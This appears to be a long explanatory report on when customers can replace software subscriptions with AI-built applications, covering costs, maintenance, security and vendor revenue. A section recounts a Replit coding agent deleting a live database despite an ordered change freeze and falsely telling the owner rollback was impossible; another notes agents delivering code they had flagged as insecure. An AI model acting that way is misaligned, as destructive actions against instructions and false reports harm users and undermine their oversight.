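Suppose one person pays $120 a year for a tool that a coding agent can copy in 20 minutes of her time. At the same $100 an hour, her time costs $33 and three years of the subscription cost $360, so she saves $327 by building. One afternoon spent finding out why the tool stopped working after an operating system update would cancel that saving, because it equals only a little over three hours of upkeep in three years, or less than six minutes a month.

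Simple software tools are easy to copy, but they are often cheap to subscribe to for the same reason. A business has to count the wages it pays for the hours spent building a replacement, though someone who enjoys tinkering may not count that time.

Replacing a subscription with a low price per seat can still save a lot of money when many people in one organisation use it. Malo and colleagues give the example of a department that pays for a screen recorder for staff to capture, trim and share clips. If 50 employees each have a subscription at $120 a year, the department pays $18,000 over three years. One home-made recorder could serve them all. Fifty users will find more faults than one, but probably not fifty times as many, and the department could spend about five hours a month on upkeep before it lost money.

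### Applications that people use once

A single-use application needs no maintenance and usually no migration or lasting hosting, but the customer pays to build and check a new one for each use. If that costs $12 each time and a subscription costs $240 a year, the two options cost the same at 20 uses a year. A customer with fewer uses saves money by generating a new application each time.

The customer could also keep the first application and reuse it. This costs $12 once, plus any upkeep it needs during the year. The table compares one hour and three hours of upkeep, at $100 an hour.

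| Uses a year | New application each time | Keep one, with $100 of upkeep | Keep one, with $300 of upkeep | Subscribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $60 | $112 | $312 | $240 |
| 10 | $120 | $112 | $312 | $240 |
| 20 | $240 | $112 | $312 | $240 |
| 40 | $480 | $112 | $312 | $240 |

If upkeep takes one hour, the customer should generate a new application each time for up to nine uses a year and keep one application for ten or more. Subscribing is never the cheapest choice in this case. If upkeep takes three hours, keeping an application always costs more than subscribing, so she should generate a new one each time for fewer than 20 uses a year and subscribe for more than 20.

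Let *g* be the cost of generating and checking an application, *n* the number of uses a year, *k* the yearly upkeep and *s* the yearly subscription price. Over the first year, generating a new application for each use costs *ng*, generating one and keeping it costs *g* + *k*, and subscribing costs *s*. Regenerating is cheaper than keeping when *n* is less than 1 + *k*/*g*, and cheaper than subscribing when *n* is less than *s*/*g*. Keeping is cheaper than subscribing when *g* + *k* is less than *s*, which in this example means upkeep below $228 a year.

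The break-even of 20 uses applies only if the customer has to pay for a whole year. If the vendor charges $20 a month and lets customers cancel at any time, two uses in the same month cost more ($24) than subscribing for that month. Single-use applications compare best on cost when the alternative is an annual contract or when uses are spread across the year.

Each new application may also contain a mistake. If one in 50 has an error that the check misses and that costs $300, the expected loss is $6 a use. This raises the cost per use to $18 and lowers the break-even to about 13 uses. Klotz notes that identical requests to an AI system can produce different results. The purchasing manager who compares bracket quotes every quarter might get one tool that includes import duty and another that doesn't, which would make the rankings impossible to compare. So she may want to keep the first tool,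 even though four new ones a year would cost only $48.

### Whether $12 is a realistic cost

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices of $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Text the model has recently read costs 20 cents per million tokens to read again. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

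The discount for rereading matters because an agent rereads its earlier work at nearly every step. In results that Tran and colleagues published on 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 used 34.7 million tokens per application. That would have cost $278 at $8 per million tokens, but the actual cost was $22.13, or about 64 cents per million.

A calculator for the bracket quotes is much smaller. Suppose the agent reads 100,000 tokens of new material, rereads a million and writes 30,000. This would cost about $2.20 with Claude Fable 5.2 and 60 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol, excluding any charge for storing the text between steps. OpenAI charges another three cents for 20 minutes in its smallest container. A user who already pays a flat monthly fee for a chat assistant may pay nothing extra.

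So $12 is more than enough for the model, but it also has to cover the time the manager spends checking the tool. At $100 an hour, the remaining $10 or $11 pays for six or seven minutes, which is about enough if the manager can work out two of the totals by hand and compare them with the tool's.

A larger application is harder to build for $12. Tran and colleagues reported that GPT-5.3-Codex, which led in March with a score of 61.8%, cost $11.91 to run per web application. By 11 November, several models scored far higher under the same marking rule and cost less.

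| Model | Model cost per application | Score on 11 November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $22.13 | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $8.11 | 91.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $6.07 | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | $0.58 | 87.7% |

The automated testing in the benchmark costs another $10 to $20 per application. With Claude Haiku 5.5, building and testing would therefore cost $16 to $26, and the $240 subscription would break even at 9 to 15 uses a year. Having a person spend half an hour on the check would cost $50 and lower the break-even to four uses.

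Further cuts in model prices can't change this much. Fifteen minutes of checking at $100 an hour costs $25, so even with a free model, the subscription becomes cheaper from the tenth use. At $30 an hour, the same check costs $7.50, and the break-even with GPT-6.2 Sol building the small calculator is about 30 uses a year.

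## What remains to be done after the code is written

Cheaper code doesn't remove the need for other work, such as a manager checking a tool's totals by hand. The strongest argument against customers replacing subscriptions with their own software is that such work accounts for most of an application's cost.

### How much of the cost comes later

Klotz cites a common rule of thumb that 60% to 80% of a program's lifetime cost goes to operating, maintaining, extending and retiring it. Suppose a program costs $100,000 over its life, including $30,000 for development. If coding agents cut the development cost by 90%, the total falls only to $73,000.

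Klotz cites three books for the rule, from 1980, 1981 and 2002, and notes that estimates range from 40% to 80%. The books appeared long before coding agents, so they can't show how the costs divide for a small tool that an agent wrote for one office.

Even when most of a program's cost comes after the code is written, the total can be small. If an agent writes a program for $22 and the owner spends $200 on it over the next three years, the later spending is 90% of the total, but that total is only $222.

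The main reply to the objection is that agents now do maintenance too. The 60% to 80% includes fixing bugs and adding features, both of which involve writing code. If agents also halved the later $70,000 in the example, the total would fall to $38,000. Klotz partly agrees. He expects agents to take over routine bug fixes, monitoring and repeated testing, which would moderately reduce running costs. But he thinks quality assurance, security oversight and adapting to new requirements will still need a lot of human work, and he also counts new costs, such as model charges and controls on AI-written code.

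The table divides the remaining work into six kinds.

| Work | What a vendor does | What a customer who builds must do | What remains after the customer discards the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Tests each release and hears about faults from many customers | Decide what counts as correct and test for it | Nothing for the old application, but each new one needs its own check |
| Security | Looks for holes and patches them for everyone | Scan the code, update outside components and fix holes | No code to attack, but leaked data and passwords are still out |
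| Access control | Supplies roles, which the customer assigns to its staff | Decide who may see what and make the application enforce it | The underlying data still needs permissions |
| Integration | Maintains connections to common products | Get access to each system and repair the connection when that system changes | No repairs, but somebody should cancel the application's access |
| Maintenance | Fixes bugs and adapts the program to new browsers and laws | Do the same, or have an agent do it | Nothing |
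| Liability | Accepts some responsibility by contract | Bear the losses itself | Responsibility for whatever people did with the application |

### Checking and maintaining the program

Checking the software takes someone who knows what the right answer looks like. Malo and colleagues cite a case in which a physicist supervised an agent writing scientific software. The program passed its numerical tests, but the physicist found a physically invalid calculation. A purchasing manager may likewise be better placed than a programmer to notice that a tool has left out import duty. But a tool built only for her has no other customers who might report the faults she misses.

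Maintenance depends partly on how easy the code is to change. Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor.

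In the first month, projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as much code as they would have without it, but this gain disappeared after two months. Code complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 42%, and warnings from automatic code checkers rose by about 30%. Both increases lasted. They were largely due to the projects having more code, but complexity was still 9% higher after adjusting for size.

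He and colleagues also estimated that doubling a project's complexity reduces the code it adds later by about 65%. This effect probably doesn't fully explain why the gain disappeared, since complexity would have had to triple to cancel it. They think some developers had stopped using Cursor. The results also come from early tools, because Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits credited to five AI assistants in 6,299 public projects, covering tools up to March 2026. It used automatic checkers on the code before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, for a total of 484,366 problems. Most of these (89%) were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make a program harder to maintain but don't usually break it. Another 6% were errors that could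 make the program fail, and 4.7% concerned security.

Of the problems the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was almost the same, 22.8%, for problems more than nine months old, so problems that aren't fixed early may remain for a long time. All the projects had at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. Most probably had somebody looking after the code, while a home-made office tool may have nobody to do that.

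The study by Liu and colleagues gives some support to the idea that agents can do maintenance. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The study had no comparison group of code written only by people, so it can't show whether AI code is worse than human code. Liu and colleagues also checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about one in seven was a false alarm.

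A customer who discards a program after one use can ignore most code smells, because nobody will edit the code later. Errors and security holes matter even if the program runs only once.

### Security flaws in finished applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found at least one vulnerability in 91% of 200 web applications written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. Three researchers had collected 9,041 such open-source applications, and they picked the 200 at random from the web applications that were online and open to the public. AI agents searched these for weaknesses, and two of the researchers checked each candidate by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of them of high or critical severity.

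Access control faults were the most widespread, affecting 64% of the applications. The smallest applications, with up to 5,000 lines of code, averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, compared with 12.4 for those with more than 20,000 lines. A customer who needs only a small tool therefore has fewer vulnerabilities to find, though the smallest applications had almost four times as many per line of code.

More than half of the vulnerabilities (55.5%) came from breaking security rules that the user's request didn't state, such as checking what people type before the program uses it. A vendor's engineers would be expected to know these rules, but a purchasing manager might never have heard of them. In other cases the agent left work unfinished. One application's login code contained a note to add a password check later, and meanwhile let in anyone who entered a registered email address.

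The researchers then tested what would have prevented such flaws. For each of 70 vulnerabilities, they restored the code to its state just before the flaw appeared and had an agent repeat the same job under eight set-ups, three times each. The table shows how often the flaw came back.

| Set-up | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6-Terra | 25.7% |
| Same request, weaker model (GPT-5.6-Luna) | 39.5% |
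| Same request, stronger model (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 26.2% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an extra set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Adding one phrase about production to the request more than halved the flaw rate, while switching from the middle model to the strongest made almost no difference. The detailed request probably did badly because the agent followed it too literally. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had noted the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. A customer can therefore reduce the danger with little effort, but no set-up removed all the flaws.

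These are open-source applications from two tools, and the researchers had no matching sample of commercial SaaS products. Subscription software has security flaws too, though a vendor has staff to look for them.

### Data that became public

In 2025 a fault in access control affected many applications built with Lovable. These applications run largely in the user's browser and keep their data in an outside database. An attacker can query that database directly, so the database has to enforce the rules on who may see which records. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that Lovable's applications often lacked secure rules, and dates the discovery to 20 March.

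NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw that could let attackers read or change data in Lovable-generated sites without logging in. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting its own application's data. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) describes a scan, offered by Lovable by the end of 2025, that uses AI models to find security problems and can fix them automatically.

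Such a scan can't protect a customer from faults in Lovable's own platform. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that on 20 April 2026 a security researcher disclosed a flaw in the interface that programs use to communicate with Lovable. According to The Stack, the researcher reported that a free account gave access to other users' source code, database passwords, chat histories and customer data. Lovable first denied a data breach, then admitted that it had accidentally made chats public, including any passwords people had pasted into them.

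Data can also leak without any fault in the code. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios confirmed several cases, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank and unredacted customer conversations from a British supplier of cabinets. The researchers said some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed a setting.

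Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that users choose whether an application is public, and that a public application is supposed to be accessible. Base44 said that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose. Red Access sells security services, so it benefits from attention to the problem, and many of the 380,000 items were presumably meant for the public. But in the confirmed cases, employees published company data that their employers would hardly have wanted online. A forgotten application stays online until its owner takes it down, and copies that other people have made will remain even then.

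### The database that Replit's agent deleted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaS business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent on a project with live data. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state, but he recovered it himself.

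SaaStr later noted that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. It also reported that within 72 hours Masad announced changes, including automatic separation of development and live databases. Replit improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code.

Replit's current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the live database. It works on a separate development database and can usually read live data through a read-only copy. The owner approves any change to the structure of the live database before it takes effect. Replit flags changes that could remove data and lets the owner try them on a temporary copy first.

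This prevents a repeat of what happened to Lemkin, but the owner can still lose data by approving the wrong thing. If the agent renames a column in the development database, the owner has to confirm to Replit that it is the same column. Otherwise, Replit treats the old column as deleted and drops its contents. A SaaS vendor's engineers would normally handle such a change without the customer knowing.

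### Connecting the application to other systems

A tool that compares bracket quotes is more useful if it can send the winning quote to the accounting system. Klotz warns that connecting a program to a company's existing systems can take much longer than building the program. Departments may have to agree on what counts as a customer or an order, and on who may change the records. He doesn't expect AI to automate these negotiations fully. Ren and colleagues' agents had a technical version of the same problem, as they struggled to get the parts of large business systems running together.

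The work also recurs. For example, when an accounting product changes how other programs connect to it, a company with its own tool has to notice the change and repair the connection. An agent may make the repair quickly if someone tells it what broke.

A single-use application avoids later repairs, but each new one needs access to the data. If the manager gives every tool its own password to the accounting system, she has to remember to cancel each password. Maintaining one approved connection for all the temporary tools would be easier for the company, if the accounting vendor allows it.

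### Who pays when something goes wrong

A company that writes its own software bears all the consequences if the software fails, including lost sales and damage to its reputation. Klotz adds that the company and its managers may be legally liable if the failure breaks the law. The suppliers of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for whether the code is correct or lawful. Lovable took the same position on customers' data when it responded to the 2025 flaw.

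*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* points out that the user is responsible for the agent's decisions but often lacks the skill to judge them. The purchasing manager can tell whether the totals look right, but probably not whether the database rules are safe.

A customer that subscribes to software still has some liability. Vendors usually limit what they will pay, and a company that loses its clients' data has to answer to those clients even if a vendor caused the loss. But the vendor can supply records, certificates and staff to deal with auditors. These matter most under laws such as the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, critical infrastructure security and medical devices. Klotz argues that established vendors have spent years preparing for these requirements, and that companies building with AI can't catch up quickly.

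Discarding the application doesn't help with any of this. If a single-use tool miscalculates 300 employees' bonuses, the company still has to correct the payments after the tool is gone.

### Depending on a model provider

According to Klotz, a company that builds its own software replaces its dependence on an application vendor with a weaker one on a model provider. Leaving an application vendor can mean converting data, retraining staff and changing the way people work. Changing model providers is usually easier, because several offer similar models.

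Depending on a model provider has its own risks. If the provider raises its prices, every later change to the program becomes more expensive. The provider may also see the company's code and data, so companies in countries with strict rules on where data may go might not be able to use some providers.

Klotz suggests that companies can limit this exposure by running openly available models on their own computers. The provider then can't see the code or charge by use. But these models are less capable than the best commercial ones, and companies that host their own tend to get improvements later.

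If the finished program never calls a model, the company needs the model provider only for changes and repairs. But if nobody on the staff can read the code, every repair requires an AI agent. A company whose application runs on an app builder's servers also depends on the builder for hosting, the database and often user accounts, much as it would on a SaaS vendor.

### What has to outlast the application

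Discarding an application ends its upkeep, but the company may need its data for years. Suppose the purchasing manager orders 400 brackets at $4.50 each from a supplier that includes delivery. A year later, an auditor asks why she turned down an offer of $4.00 each. She did so because the other supplier charged $300 for delivery, which raised its price to $4.75 per bracket. If the quotes and the calculation existed only in the discarded tool, she can't prove this.

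She should therefore save both with the order, along with an audit trail, which is a record of who approved it and when. The natural place for these is the company's system of record, the application that holds its authoritative data, such as its accounts, payroll or customer file. A shared folder may be enough for a small purchase. A temporary tool's own hosting is a poor place to keep them. Replit, for example, permanently deletes a database seven days after its owner removes it.

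The lasting system should also handle permissions. If each temporary tool has its own rules about who may see what, each new tool could get them wrong. It is safer if the tool logs in with the manager's own account and the accounting system decides which records she can open. Then even a badly written tool can't fetch records she has no right to see. This protection is lost if she gives the tool an administrator's password, and it doesn't stop her from publishing the results by mistake.

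Some single-use applications, such as a calculator for comparing two phone plans, need no system of record. But most business tasks start with company data or end by changing it. The furniture maker could generate a new tool each quarter to compare quotes instead of subscribing to one, but it would still need its accounting system to record the orders and pay the suppliers.

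## How substitution would reduce a vendor's revenue

The furniture maker still pays for its accounting system. But if it would otherwise have subscribed to a program for comparing quotes, a vendor has lost a sale without knowing it.

A vendor will probably lose new sales first, because a company that hasn't signed yet has the least to give up. Existing customers who can build their own applications may then bargain for a lower price, drop optional features, pay for fewer seats or cancel, probably in roughly that order.

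### Five ways to lose revenue

The invented vendor again has 1,000 customers, each paying $30 a month for each of 20 seats, for a total of $7.2 million a year. Suppose $10 of the $30 pays for an optional reporting feature. The table shows five ways 100 companies could act and how much revenue the vendor would lose in each case.

| What 100 companies do | Revenue lost per year | Fall in net revenue retention | Figure that would reveal it |
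|---|---|---|---|
| Decide not to sign up | $720,000 | None | Sales to new customers |
| Renew at a 20% discount | $144,000 | 2 points | Average price per seat |
| Drop the reporting feature | $240,000 | 3.3 points | Add-ons per customer |
| Cut 20 seats to 15 | $180,000 | 2.5 points | Seats per customer |
| Cancel | $720,000 | 10 points | Customer churn |

Companies that never become customers don't affect net revenue retention, because the calculation starts from the customers the vendor had a year ago. Next year's figure will also exclude them, along with any seats they would have added. When an existing customer builds a function instead of buying a second product, its spending grows less than it would have. This lowers net revenue retention, though the vendor can't easily distinguish the effect from ordinary slow growth.

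Skipped purchases seem fairly common. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could build the same thing with coding agents. The share ranged from 17% in the public and social sector to 41% in technology. The question covered features as well as whole products, so an organisation that skipped a $10 add-on counts the same as one that turned down a million-dollar contract.

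The other four losses all lower net revenue retention, but growth among other customers can hide them. SaaStr's *High NRR Can Mask a Lot of Problems* describes a vendor that is little concerned about losing a few $10,000 customers because it has sold $100,000 of extras to others. Gross revenue retention avoids this problem. The preferred method in the *Gross Revenue Retention (GRR) Metric Standards Document* (2023) compares what each customer pays now with what it paid a year ago and counts the smaller amount, so the result can't exceed 100%. In the earlier example, the invented vendor loses 80 customers but sells more seats to the rest, so its net revenue retention is about 101% but its gross revenue retention is only 92%.

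Outsiders seldom see gross retention. Ordway (2024) checked the investor filings of 135 listed software companies and found that 97 reported net retention and only 10 reported gross retention. About half of those reporting net retention used a non-standard calculation or left out some customers, products or contracts. Investors usually have to guess whether customers are dropping features from the net figure and what the company says about prices and seats.

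HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, describes most of these losses in the risk section of its annual report for 2025. Customers may renew at a lower tier, with fewer seats, for a shorter time or not at all. The company may also have to cut prices to compete, and it lists software made by vibe coding among the alternatives its customers might consider. Companies include even unlikely risks in such sections, so these warnings don't show that the losses had begun. HubSpot also warns that a fall in sales or renewals may show up late in its results.

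A customer can give up seats without cutting staff. Suppose five of its 20 users only look up the status of orders. A home-made page that reads the data through one approved connection could serve all five, and the customer could give up those five seats. The vendor's figures would show the same drop in seats as if the customer had laid off five people.

Customers can also keep subscribing but move their usage elsewhere. *Will Agentic AI Disrupt SaaS?*, a report by the consultancy Bain (Crawford, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025), describes a scenario called "spending compresses", in which people still do part of the work but other companies' AI agents connect to the vendor's product and take over some of what made it valuable. Its examples are building contact lists in HubSpot and the task boards on Monday.com. The vendor may keep such a customer for years but struggle to sell it anything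 more.

### How a threat to build limits the price

A customer can pay less without building anything. Malo and colleagues point out that if customers could credibly build their own software, vendors may lower prices or change how they package their products before any vendor loses a sale.

The worked example of the purchase-approval program shows how far the price could fall. The company pays $40,000 a year for the subscription and spends another $10,000 a year on administration. Building a replacement and running it for three years would cost $80,600. Administering the subscription over the same period would cost $30,000, so subscribing would cost the same as replacing the program if the three years of fees totaled $50,600. That is about $16,900 a year, 58% below the current price.

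The company would probably pay more than that to avoid the trouble of running its own software. If it values convenience and having a vendor to call at $8,000 a year, it should renew at any price up to about $24,900. That limit also depends on estimates that neither side can check.

| Situation | Highest annual price at which subscribing costs no more than building |
|---|---|
| Original estimates | $16,900 |
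| Replacement also needs $10,000 of administration a year | $26,900 |
| Replacement needs 25 hours of maintenance a month and fails twice as expensively | $39,900 |
| New customer, with nothing to migrate but $9,000 to pay for connecting the vendor's product | $12,200 |
| Company has already built the replacement | $8,200 |

Under the more pessimistic estimates of maintenance and failures, threatening to build a replacement gives a customer almost no bargaining power, and the vendor can keep its price. Once a company has built its own application, however, it can't recover the $26,000 it spent at the start. To win that company back, the vendor would have to charge less than the application's running costs, which puts its price at $8,200 before allowing for the cost of moving back. A vendor that believes the threat therefore has good reason to offer the discount before the customer builds.

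The vendor can also afford the discount. If its gross margin on the $40,000 contract is 80%, serving this customer costs $8,000 a year. Cutting the price to $16,900 would reduce the annual gross profit from $32,000 to $8,900, a fall of 72%, but losing the customer would eliminate it entirely. However, other customers may hear of the discount and ask for the same.

Some customers already use the threat of replacing software with AI to negotiate renewals. In OnlyCFO's *It's a Buyer's Market* (2026), a pseudonymous finance chief describes the routine. The customer sends a cancellation notice more than three months ahead, waits for the vendor's offer and ignores it. When the vendor follows up, the customer says, "We are looking at doing some stuff internally with AI instead." Leaving is an optional last step, for cases where the threat is real. This is one person's account, but it suggests that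 vendors may be giving discounts to customers who have built nothing and don't intend to.

A customer can bluff about building its own software only if the vendor can't tell that it lacks the ability. Klotz argues that a company needs a minimum of skill in AI development to build its own software, however favourable the costs are. A vendor that knows its customers well may be able to refuse a discount to a company with no technical staff and grant one to a company with engineers to spare.

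*The Latest Enterprise Software Earnings Reveals CIOs' Risks And Leverage*, by the research company Forrester, advises buyers that vendors become much more flexible in negotiations when their growth slows. The resulting discounts slow growth further, which can lead to more discounts. Pricing by usage may instead strengthen the vendor's position. According to Forrester's *2026 H1 Enterprise Software Earnings Reveal A New Vendor Power Play*, a customer's usage gives the vendor a baseline at the next renewal, so a customer that used the product heavily may have trouble arguing that it could do without it.

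### Why small losses matter

Suppose a customer pays $10,000 a year and the vendor's gross margin is 80%. The vendor earns $8,000 a year in gross profit for as long as the customer stays. If 10% of customers leave each year, the expected profit is $8,000 in the first year, $7,200 in the second, $6,480 in the third and so on. The sum of the whole series, called the customer's lifetime value, has a simple formula:

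lifetime value = annual gross profit ÷ annual churn

Raising churn from 10% to 15% a year cuts the customer's value by a third, from $80,000 to about $53,300, even though 85 in 100 customers still renew each year. These figures don't account for later payments being worth less. With a discount rate of 10% a year, the values are $44,000 and $35,200, a loss of 20%.

The effect is larger after subtracting the cost of winning the customer. If the vendor spent $50,000 on marketing and sales to sign this customer, the undiscounted figures leave it with $30,000 at 10% churn and $3,300 at 15%. The vendor would probably respond to higher churn by cutting its sales budget, which would reduce new sales further.

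Price cuts have a similar effect, because a discount doesn't reduce the cost of serving the customer. A 10% discount lowers the vendor's gross profit from $8,000 to $7,000, or by 12.5%. With churn at 15% as well, the lifetime value is about $46,700.

Substitution would reduce a vendor's growth rate proportionally more than its revenue. Next year's revenue is what existing customers pay plus what new customers pay. A vendor with revenue of $100 million, net revenue retention of 110% and new sales equal to 10% of current revenue would grow 20%, to $120 million. If retention dropped to 100% and new sales to 7%, it would grow 7%, to $107 million.

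No part of the business has to collapse for this to happen. The table shows one way to get there.

| Share of last year's revenue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to cancellations | 5% | 8% |
| Lost to discounts, dropped add-ons and fewer seats | 3% | 6% |
| Gained from existing customers who buy more | 18% | 14% |
| Gained from new customers | 10% | 7% |
| Growth | 20% | 7% |

No line changes by more than four points. At 20% annual growth, the vendor's $100 million in revenue would become $249 million in five years, compared with $140 million at 7%. Investors pay for expected growth, so a vendor's share price can fall long before its revenue does.

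Asana, which sells project management software, reported net revenue retention of 96% for the last quarter of its 2026 financial year. It grew by 9% that year, and Tunguz (2026) notes in *The Sword of Damocles in Software* that this required new customers worth about 13% of its existing revenue. With retention of 110%, the same new sales would have produced growth of about 23%. Tunguz, an investor in software companies, thinks both competitors and AI agents can copy what Asana does. These figures can't show how much either affected Asana's retention.

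### Why bundles are vulnerable

Vendors usually sell many features for one price, and most customers use only some of them. This has worked well because customers value different features. Suppose a product has two features, invoicing and scheduling. A law firm would pay $70 a month for invoicing and $30 for scheduling, while a hair salon would pay $30 for invoicing and $70 for scheduling. If the vendor sells the features separately at $70 each, it sells one to each customer and earns $140 a month. If it sells them together for $100, both customers buy, and it earns $200.

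Now suppose either customer can build and run any one feature for $40 a month. The law firm can build the invoicing it values at $70 and come out $30 ahead. It gains nothing by buying the bundle at $100, which is exactly what the bundle is worth to it, so the vendor has to lower the price to about $70 to keep the firm. The salon can do the same with scheduling. The vendor's revenue drops from $200 to $140, even though neither customer has left and neither could cheaply replace the whole product.

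A product with hundreds of features can still lose customers to applications built on request. The vendor may need all of those features to serve its whole market, but each customer has to copy only the ones it uses. Adding more features won't help the vendor keep a customer that doesn't want them.

Bundles protect vendors against cancellation, since a company that still needs one feature has to keep paying for the whole product. But most business software comes in tiers or with optional modules, so the company can downgrade instead. OnlyCFO writes that add-ons make up more than half the price of many tools and expects a lot of downgrades in 2026. Some of them will happen for reasons other than companies building their own software. For example, one of OnlyCFO's vendors released a free module that did 80% of what another vendor charged $50,000 a year for.

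### Why customers may keep subscribing

The simplest reason customers keep a subscription is inertia. Many contracts renew automatically, and a busy manager may not think a small saving is worth an argument with colleagues who like the current product. OnlyCFO tries to remove automatic renewal from every contract and, if the vendor refuses, sends notice of non-renewal the day after signing. Few customers are likely to be that careful. But inertia doesn't help vendors win new customers, because a company that puts off deciding about a product it has never used doesn't buy it.

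Long contracts slow the loss of customers. Suppose 15% of customers leave when their contracts expire. With one-year contracts, the vendor loses 15% of its customers a year. With three-year contracts spread evenly over time, only a third come up for renewal each year, so it loses 5%. The customer paying $10,000 a year is then worth $160,000 instead of $53,300. Some of this protection may disappear if customers use the three years to prepare to leave.

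Many vendors don't have long contracts with their customers. Nearly all of HubSpot's subscription periods are a year or less. Where contracts have been longer, some customers now want shorter ones. Shopifreaks' *Businesses are demanding shorter contracts and favorable terms from SaaS providers* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, gives two examples. Ralliant, which sells sensor components, cut five-year contracts to between one and three years so that it can switch off old applications as AI agents take over more of the work. The IT services company Ibex went from three- or four-year contracts to one-year contracts to try vendors' AI features without a long commitment.

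Buyers may even pay more for contracts that let them leave sooner. In IT Brew's *Companies are signing shorter, more costly software contracts* (2026), Ed Frederici, chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, said he knowingly pays a slightly higher price to avoid long deals for AI tools, where a better product may appear at any time. If buyers of ordinary business software do the same, vendors will earn slightly more per year from each customer, but those customers will be able to leave sooner.

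A fixed subscription fee also makes budgeting easier, because maintenance costs are hard to predict. AI can be an unpredictable expense too. About 20% of respondents to a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues said that running costs, including charges for model use, had limited their organisation's use of AI. This advantage of subscribing is smaller when the vendor charges by usage, because the customer's bill then varies too. Forrester advises buyers to plan for double-digit increases in token use even if they add no new uses.

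Shared data and training are probably stronger reasons to stay. When a sales team, a finance department and a warehouse all work from the same customer records, one department can't leave without copying the records or connecting its own tool to them. Crawford and colleagues argue that systems of record have an advantage because their long activity histories and built-in rules for approvals and compliance would be expensive to copy. Staff also know how to use the existing product. Retraining 50 people for four hours each at $50 an hour would cost $10,000 and raise the highest price in the purchase-approval example by about $3,300 a year. Klotz expects these ties to get stronger as vendors add AI assistants that adapt to each customer's way of working.

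Cancellation is still possible. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* reports that Greenleaf Management, a property investment manager with about 55 employees, replaced Salesforce with its own application.

Finally, vendors can use coding agents too. A vendor that spends $10 million a year on development and $200 on serving each of its 10,000 customers needs $1,200 from each customer to break even. If agents cut its development cost by 80%, it needs only $400. Few customers could build and maintain a comparable product for that, so the vendor could nearly always undercut them. If it cut its price to $400, it might keep every customer, but its revenue would fall from $12 million to $4 million. Vendors may instead spend the savings on new features, as Klotz expects, but then customers who use only a small part of the product would still have a reason to build their own.

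## Which established products are exposed and which are protected

A customer who needs only a small part of a product may still find that part hard to replace. The furniture maker could replace a screen recorder in an afternoon, but it would be rash to build its own payroll software, even if it needed only the monthly pay run.

### What makes a product easy or hard to replace

Eight features account for most of the difference between exposed and protected products. Six affect the costs of building that Malo and colleagues listed. A customer can't get the other two, proprietary data and network effects, by writing code.

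| Feature | Easy to replace | Hard to replace | What makes the hard case hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowness of the task | Merging PDF files | Running a factory's purchasing, stock and accounts | Implementation |
| Number of people who share it | One person's image editor | A customer file that sales, finance and support all edit | Migration, access control and upkeep |
| Whether the customer can check the output | A cropped picture | Tax withheld from wages in 20 states | Verification |
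| Regulation | A rota for the office kitchen | Patients' medical records | Verification, upkeep and liability |
| Integrations | A program that only opens and saves files | A program that exchanges data with a bank and a warehouse | Implementation and upkeep |
| Proprietary data | A loan calculator | Credit ratings of other companies | The customer has no way to collect the data |
| Network effects | A private notebook | A marketplace where suppliers already have accounts | The other users are elsewhere |
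| Cost of failure | A lost screen recording | A wrong payment to every supplier | Expected losses |

Coding agents help most with implementation, so a product's breadth protects its vendor less than it used to. They help less with judging whether the result is right. A purchasing manager can see that a picture is badly cropped, but she can't tell from a payslip whether the program applied this year's tax rules.

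A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. A company could copy a supplier marketplace's software perfectly, but the copy would have no suppliers on it. File formats have a similar but weaker effect, so a studio that exchanges layered Photoshop files with clients can't easily leave Adobe.

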